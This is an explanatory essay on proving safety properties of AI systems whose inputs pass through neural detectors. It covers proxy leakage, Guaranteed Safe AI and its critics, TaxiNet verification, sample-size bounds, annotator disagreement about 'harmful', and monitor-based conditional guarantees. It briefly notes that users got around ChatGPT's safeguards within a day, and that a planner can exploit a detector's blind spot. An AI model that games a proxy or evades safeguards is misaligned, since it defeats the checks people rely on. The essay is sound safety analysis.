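How much leakage matters depends on what uses the score. For example, if the score for "pedestrian present" is 0.97 for pedestrians in daylight and 0.93 at dusk, it also encodes the lighting.

Leakage does not affect a fixed rule that reads only a 0 or 1, because both scores become 1 and the car brakes. The inequality above holds whatever else the score contains. Missed pedestrians and unfamiliar conditions can still make the rule fail. A fixed rule needs only two of the four conditions for a predicate to mean its name, the two about correctness.

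A learned component, such as a network that chooses how hard to brake from several soft scores, can use this difference, so its decision may depend on the light. An engineer can still prove that the network brakes for every pedestrian score above 0.5, whatever the other scores are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that check a network's output for a whole set of inputs at once. Researchers have used such tools to verify a learned emergency braking system together with a model of the car. Leakage cannot invalidate this kind of proof, because it covers every value that a leaky score above 0.5 could take.

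Even benign leakage invalidates a proof that the decision depends only on the named facts, such as a proof that a pedestrian's skin colour does not affect braking.

An auditor reads the scores after a crash to find out what was in front of the car and why it braked late. A wrong score gives a wrong answer to the first question, and a score that encodes the light as well as the pedestrian cannot settle the second. A detector can therefore be good enough for emergency braking but not for investigating a crash.

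### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes an ambitious proposal for safety proofs about AI. In its design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

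Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0 (none) to Level 7 (a complete description of what humans want). A Level 4 specification is a logical formula that uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. "Pedestrian present" could be a predicate in such a formula.

A proxy that works in normal situations can fail once a system optimizes for it, which is a worse problem than random error. Suppose a planner chooses among 10,000 routes, all with pedestrians on them, and the detector misses the pedestrians on only one. A random choice would land on that route one time in 10,000, but a planner that searches for a route where "pedestrian present" is false will choose it every time.

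Specifying safety for the whole system, which Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss, can reduce the problem. "The car never hits anyone" can refer to the positions of cars and people in the world model, so the specification needs no neural predicate. The detector is then an ordinary component that makes errors, and the world model has to describe those errors correctly.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that engineers verified that the Perseverance rover's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but proved nothing about the rover's landing on Mars. By an analysis that Dickson cites, perfect software would remove only about 20% of a Mars mission's failure risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a proof relative to a world model,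 someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a world model has to be *sound* but not exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. For a detector, the equivalent would be "it misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand". This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a perfect model, but someone still has to find a bound that is both true and strong enough to support a safety guarantee. "It may miss any pedestrian" is sound but too weak to support one.

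Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but moving it can help. A detector's miss rate is much easier to measure than a car's rate of fatal crashes, since every pedestrian the car meets tests the detector.

The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to demonstrate this kind of guarantee. ARIA (2025) reported that the programme was broadening from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, including for software and hardware. A later update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The gap between symbols and facts is smaller in these areas because, for example, whether a program reads memory it shouldn't is largely a fact about the program, and a proof about it doesn't depend on camera input.

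### Replacing the camera with error rates

For systems that do need a camera, researchers have put measured error rates into the proof. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is heading. No one can write down a formula for every image the camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities, which they measured on 11,108 images. This is the part for heading:

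| True heading | Network's estimate: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the plane's true heading. The controller steers using that estimate, and the plane moves. A program called a *probabilistic model checker* then computes the exact chance, within this model, that the plane ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The method works for a network of any size because the table depends only on the network's outputs.

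As Păsăreanu and colleagues state, the result assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the same network, TaxiNet, estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition and computed the worst-case chance of leaving the safe range during two periods of 20 steps, for a plane that starts on the centre line and heads straight with at least 90% probability.

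| Lighting | Worst-case chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a figure about ten times too high on a bright day and far too low in the dark. It models the light at each step as an independent random draw, as if day and night could alternate from one image to the next.

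Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for conditions that follow each other in an unknown order. If the plane has at most a chance ε of an error in each period, and each period leaves it in a state from which the same bound applies again, then the chance of an error over k periods is at most

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

Even with ε at 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 periods. An expert also has to list the conditions in advance, and the proof does not cover any condition missing from the list, such as fog.

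*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the size of errors instead of counting them. In the simplest form of *conformal prediction*, you collect N past errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest, and a new error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger. The verifier then computes every state the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the bound, and checks that none is unsafe. Geng and colleagues calculate separate bounds for different states because, for instance, a camera image may blur at high speed. The separate bounds gave tighter results for a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car.

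The guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, which roughly means that the new drive comes from the same source as the old ones. The method also suits numerical predicates better than yes-or-no ones. It can bound the error in a pedestrian's estimated distance, but the error in "pedestrian present" is always 0 or 1, so there the method only estimates how often the detector is wrong.

### How many tests does a small miss rate need?

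Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a detector with p = 10⁻⁶ would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

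If the detector misses one pedestrian during the tests, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7 million. In general, n tests without a miss support an upper bound of about 3/n on the miss rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles without needing intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. "Probably" is weak here, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without intervention. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive three million miles without intervention. They add that the inference can also fail if, for example, other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

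Three million images also provide fewer than three million independent tests. A camera that films one pedestrian for ten seconds at 30 images a second produces 300 images, and if the detector misses the pedestrian in one of them, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in many others. At 300 images per encounter, three million images contain only 10,000 encounters, which support a bound of about one in 3,300.

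The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If only 30 of three million independent tests show a person walking along a motorway, the detector could find all 30 and still have a miss rate of nearly 10% on motorways. A detector that relies partly on zebra crossings could pass these tests.

The taxiing study has the same problem on a small scale. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading led to the estimate "right", so the model assigns this mistake a probability of zero, although the data are compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the overall result, but they left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. They could also cover only four steps within a two-hour limit.

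Redundant detectors could reduce the amount of testing needed if their misses are independent. Suppose a camera detector and a radar detector each miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand. With independent misses, both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million, and fewer than 4,000 tests of each detector without a miss would support this bound with 95% confidence. But if the radar detector misses half of the pedestrians that the camera detector misses, perhaps because both networks learned to rely on crossings, the combined miss rate could be as high as one in 2,000. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this dependence.

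### "Pedestrian present" and "harmful"

All these calculations assume that each test has a correct answer. A test for "pedestrian present" nearly always does, because someone can go and look. An engineer can decide in advance how to count borderline cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle or leaning out of a parked car.

Many proposed safety rules for chatbots use the predicate "harmful", which is harder to check. *DisaBench* (2026) had annotators label language-model responses as harmful or safe to people with disabilities. They disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs (27%). Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.31 and was as low as 0.10 between some annotators. They agreed on which kinds of prompts were worse than others, but differed mainly on how severe the harm was.

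More careful annotators would probably still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), one expert gave 332 of 360 chatbot responses a score of 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. This looks like a difference in standards rather than carelessness. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that annotators who disagreed about harm usually differed by only one step on the scale, which is a minor disagreement unless that step separates "safe" from "harmful". Ratings also depend on whom the harm would affect. Annotators in *Just a strange pic* (2025) rated images as less harmful to themselves than to other people.

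With labels like these, a miss rate of one in a million has no clear meaning. A detector could have no misses by one annotator's standard and thousands by another's. A designer can make the predicate definite, for example by defining "harmful" as "at least one of these four annotators would object", and then measure the miss rate, but the proof is then about those four people's judgement.

Another option is to replace "harmful" with a narrower property that one can check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a broader test for viruses that would block any sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter a human cell. This cautious rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Even so, a proof that a sequence passes the test would not show that the sequence is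 harmless, because, as Dickson points out, DNA can also cause harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell.

The same reply concedes that this approach is not promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Some users also deliberately search for failures, so a low miss rate on random tests offers little protection. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

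### Guarantees with conditions

A guarantee is possible for a checkable predicate if the guarantee states its conditions. Zheng and colleagues argue that a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" should also report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable, and should output "unknown" when those conditions do not hold.

Let D stand for the conditions that the tests covered, and suppose that a *monitor* watches for unfamiliar inputs and makes the car brake when it raises an alarm. The car can then fail to brake for a pedestrian in only two ways. Either the detector misses the pedestrian under tested conditions, or the conditions are new and the monitor does not notice. This gives

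$$\Pr(\text{not } B \mid P) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{not } \hat P \mid P, D) \;+\; \Pr(\text{not } D,\ \text{no alarm} \mid P).$$

Suppose the miss rate under tested conditions is one in a million, one encounter in a thousand happens under new conditions, and the monitor detects 99% of those. The bound is then 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from new conditions that the monitor fails to detect. A better monitor would therefore lower the bound more than three million more tests on familiar streets, which would hardly change it.

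A conditional safety guarantee needs a monitor to check whether its conditions hold. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* welcomes monitors but argues that they would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, which is true only if the guarantee is unconditional.

Real monitors can be much weaker than the one in this example. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave TaxiNet a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after too many failures in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images and raised the accuracy of the heading estimates from 70% to 76%. By their published counts, it rejected about a third of the images whose heading the network got wrong and 840 whose heading the network got right. The guard was designed to detect errors above 5 degrees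 or 1 metre, which do not correspond exactly to the three headings. Their model also assumes that each new image has an independent chance of passing, but if one photograph of a dark taxiway fails, the next will probably fail too.

A monitor for unfamiliar images may not detect a proxy either. Motorways and people are both familiar, so an image of a person on a motorway may not raise an alarm even if the detector misses the person because there is no crossing. Testers have to vary people and crossings separately. Zheng and colleagues recommend generating tests from a structured description of the scene, in which testers can add or remove pedestrians, vehicles and parts of the road individually, instead of altering pixels at random.

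Empty crossings are the easiest place to start testing, because they are common and the test puts no one at risk. If the detector outputs "pedestrian" at an empty crossing, it is using the crossing as a proxy, even though braking unnecessarily does not break the rule. But a detector that needs to see both a person and a crossing would pass this test, and only images of people away from crossings would reveal that it depends on the crossing.
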